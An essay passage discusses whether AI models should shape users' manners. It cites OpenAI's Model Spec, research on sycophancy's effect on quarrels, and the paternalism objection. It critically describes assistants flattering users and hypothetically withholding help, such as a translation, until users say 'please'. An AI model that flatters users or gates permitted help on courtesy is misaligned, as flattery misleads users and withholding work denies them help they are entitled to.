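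Parts of OpenAI's Model Spec could apply to people other than the assistant's user, such as a colleague who gets a curt message or a flatmate who never gets an apology. According to the summary in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. This would give a model a reason to consider the flatmate when a user asks for advice about a quarrel with them.

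Norm transfer is less direct. A user who has become used to a partner that never objects might treat a colleague worse, even if the colleague never came up in the conversation. The norms the Spec mentions govern the model's conduct, so a model could follow them perfectly while its users became less patient with each other.

The value of minimising harm might apply more broadly, because Newsroom America describes it as including the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. For now, a developer can fairly call lasting changes in users' manners a hypothesis. If long-term experiments showed that a deferential assistant made people harsher towards their colleagues, that consequence would become foreseeable, and OpenAI would have grounds under its Spec to change the assistant.

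Anthropic's approach, if Mowshowitz describes it correctly, would deal with this differently, because a document that emphasises character relies less on anticipating each kind of harm. A considerate adviser would wonder how the flatmate felt even if no rule mentioned flatmates. But an assistant with good character still wouldn't know about effects it can't see. Even a considerate person might not realise that being endlessly obliging was making someone else impatient. Both approaches therefore depend on researchers measuring what happens after the conversation.

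### The objection that shaping manners is paternalistic

An assistant that withheld help, such as a translation, until its users said "please" would be teaching manners to adults who hadn't asked for the lesson, as if they were children. It would also apply one company's idea of courtesy to people from many cultures, in some of which a direct request is polite.

In its earlier announcement, OpenAI endorsed intellectual freedom, which it explained as the idea that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. The new Spec warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants puts its own judgement in place of theirs, "risking paternalism or worse".

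The usual answer is that an assistant has to respond to a bare command somehow, and any response may shape the user's habits, so a developer that leaves the default alone isn't neutral. Obeying instantly and adding a compliment also teaches the user something, even if nobody planned it. Gu and colleagues argue that training that rewards compliance already encourages a one-sided way of talking.

An assistant can't avoid influencing its users, but that doesn't justify every kind of influence. Parents can't avoid influencing their adult children either, and they can still interfere too much. An assistant needs a stronger reason to correct its user's behaviour than to control its own. Leaving out flattery restricts only the assistant, while telling someone to rephrase a request restricts the user.

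That reason could come from the effect on other people. Strictly, paternalism means overriding someone's choices for their own good, but Gu and colleagues are mainly worried about how users treat others. Preventing harm to others is a more widely accepted reason to interfere, though it requires evidence that the harm occurs. That evidence is reasonably good for flattering advice about a specific quarrel and poor for the claim that months of blunt commands make people rude. It therefore supports making assistants less flattering much better than it supports having them teach courtesy.

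Openness also matters, because people can object to a default they know about and can change it if the developer lets them. Most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. An assistant that secretly rewarded politeness by giving better answers would be harder to defend than one with a visible setting, even if both had the same effect.

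Settings don't solve everything, because the person who chooses them isn't always the person affected. A shop might make its customer service chatbot always deferential because customers enjoy it. If those customers were then more demanding when they reached a human agent, the agent would have to deal with the effects of a choice they had no say in. Gu and colleagues propose marking the handover, which would at least remind customers that they were now talking to a person.

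### Where evidence can guide the choice

Evidence is most useful once a developer has decided what it wants to avoid. A developer that doesn't want its assistant to make quarrels harder to mend has good grounds to reduce sycophancy, because Cheng and colleagues tested that effect directly in three experiments. The evidence against changing an assistant's style from one reply to the next is weaker. Results so far don't justify a confident choice about how humanlike an assistant should be, but researchers could study this by giving people the same warm assistant with more or fewer signs of human feeling, then observing how they treat a stranger.

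Experiments cannot settle how much user satisfaction a developer should give up for the sake of someone outside the conversation. Suppose a more candid assistant made users somewhat more willing to repair a relationship, but some of them left for a competitor that flattered them. Even if researchers measured both effects precisely, people could still disagree about whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

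Variety in language raises a similar problem. Someone whose emails become a little more like everyone else's may lose nothing they care about, and may even be pleased with the result. Any loss would fall on the public, who would have fewer ways of saying things. User ratings wouldn't measure that loss, so developers would have to decide that variety is worth protecting for its own sake.

On rudeness, there is neither evidence nor agreement about values. Developers still have to decide how an assistant should respond to it, and it makes sense to start with the measures that ask least of users. An assistant can answer blunt requests plainly, leave out the praise and object briefly to abuse, without requiring anyone to say "please". If experiments later showed that rewarding courtesy improved how people treated each other, the developer could add it as an option. Years of correcting people's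 manners would be harder to justify if the corrections turned out to have made no difference.
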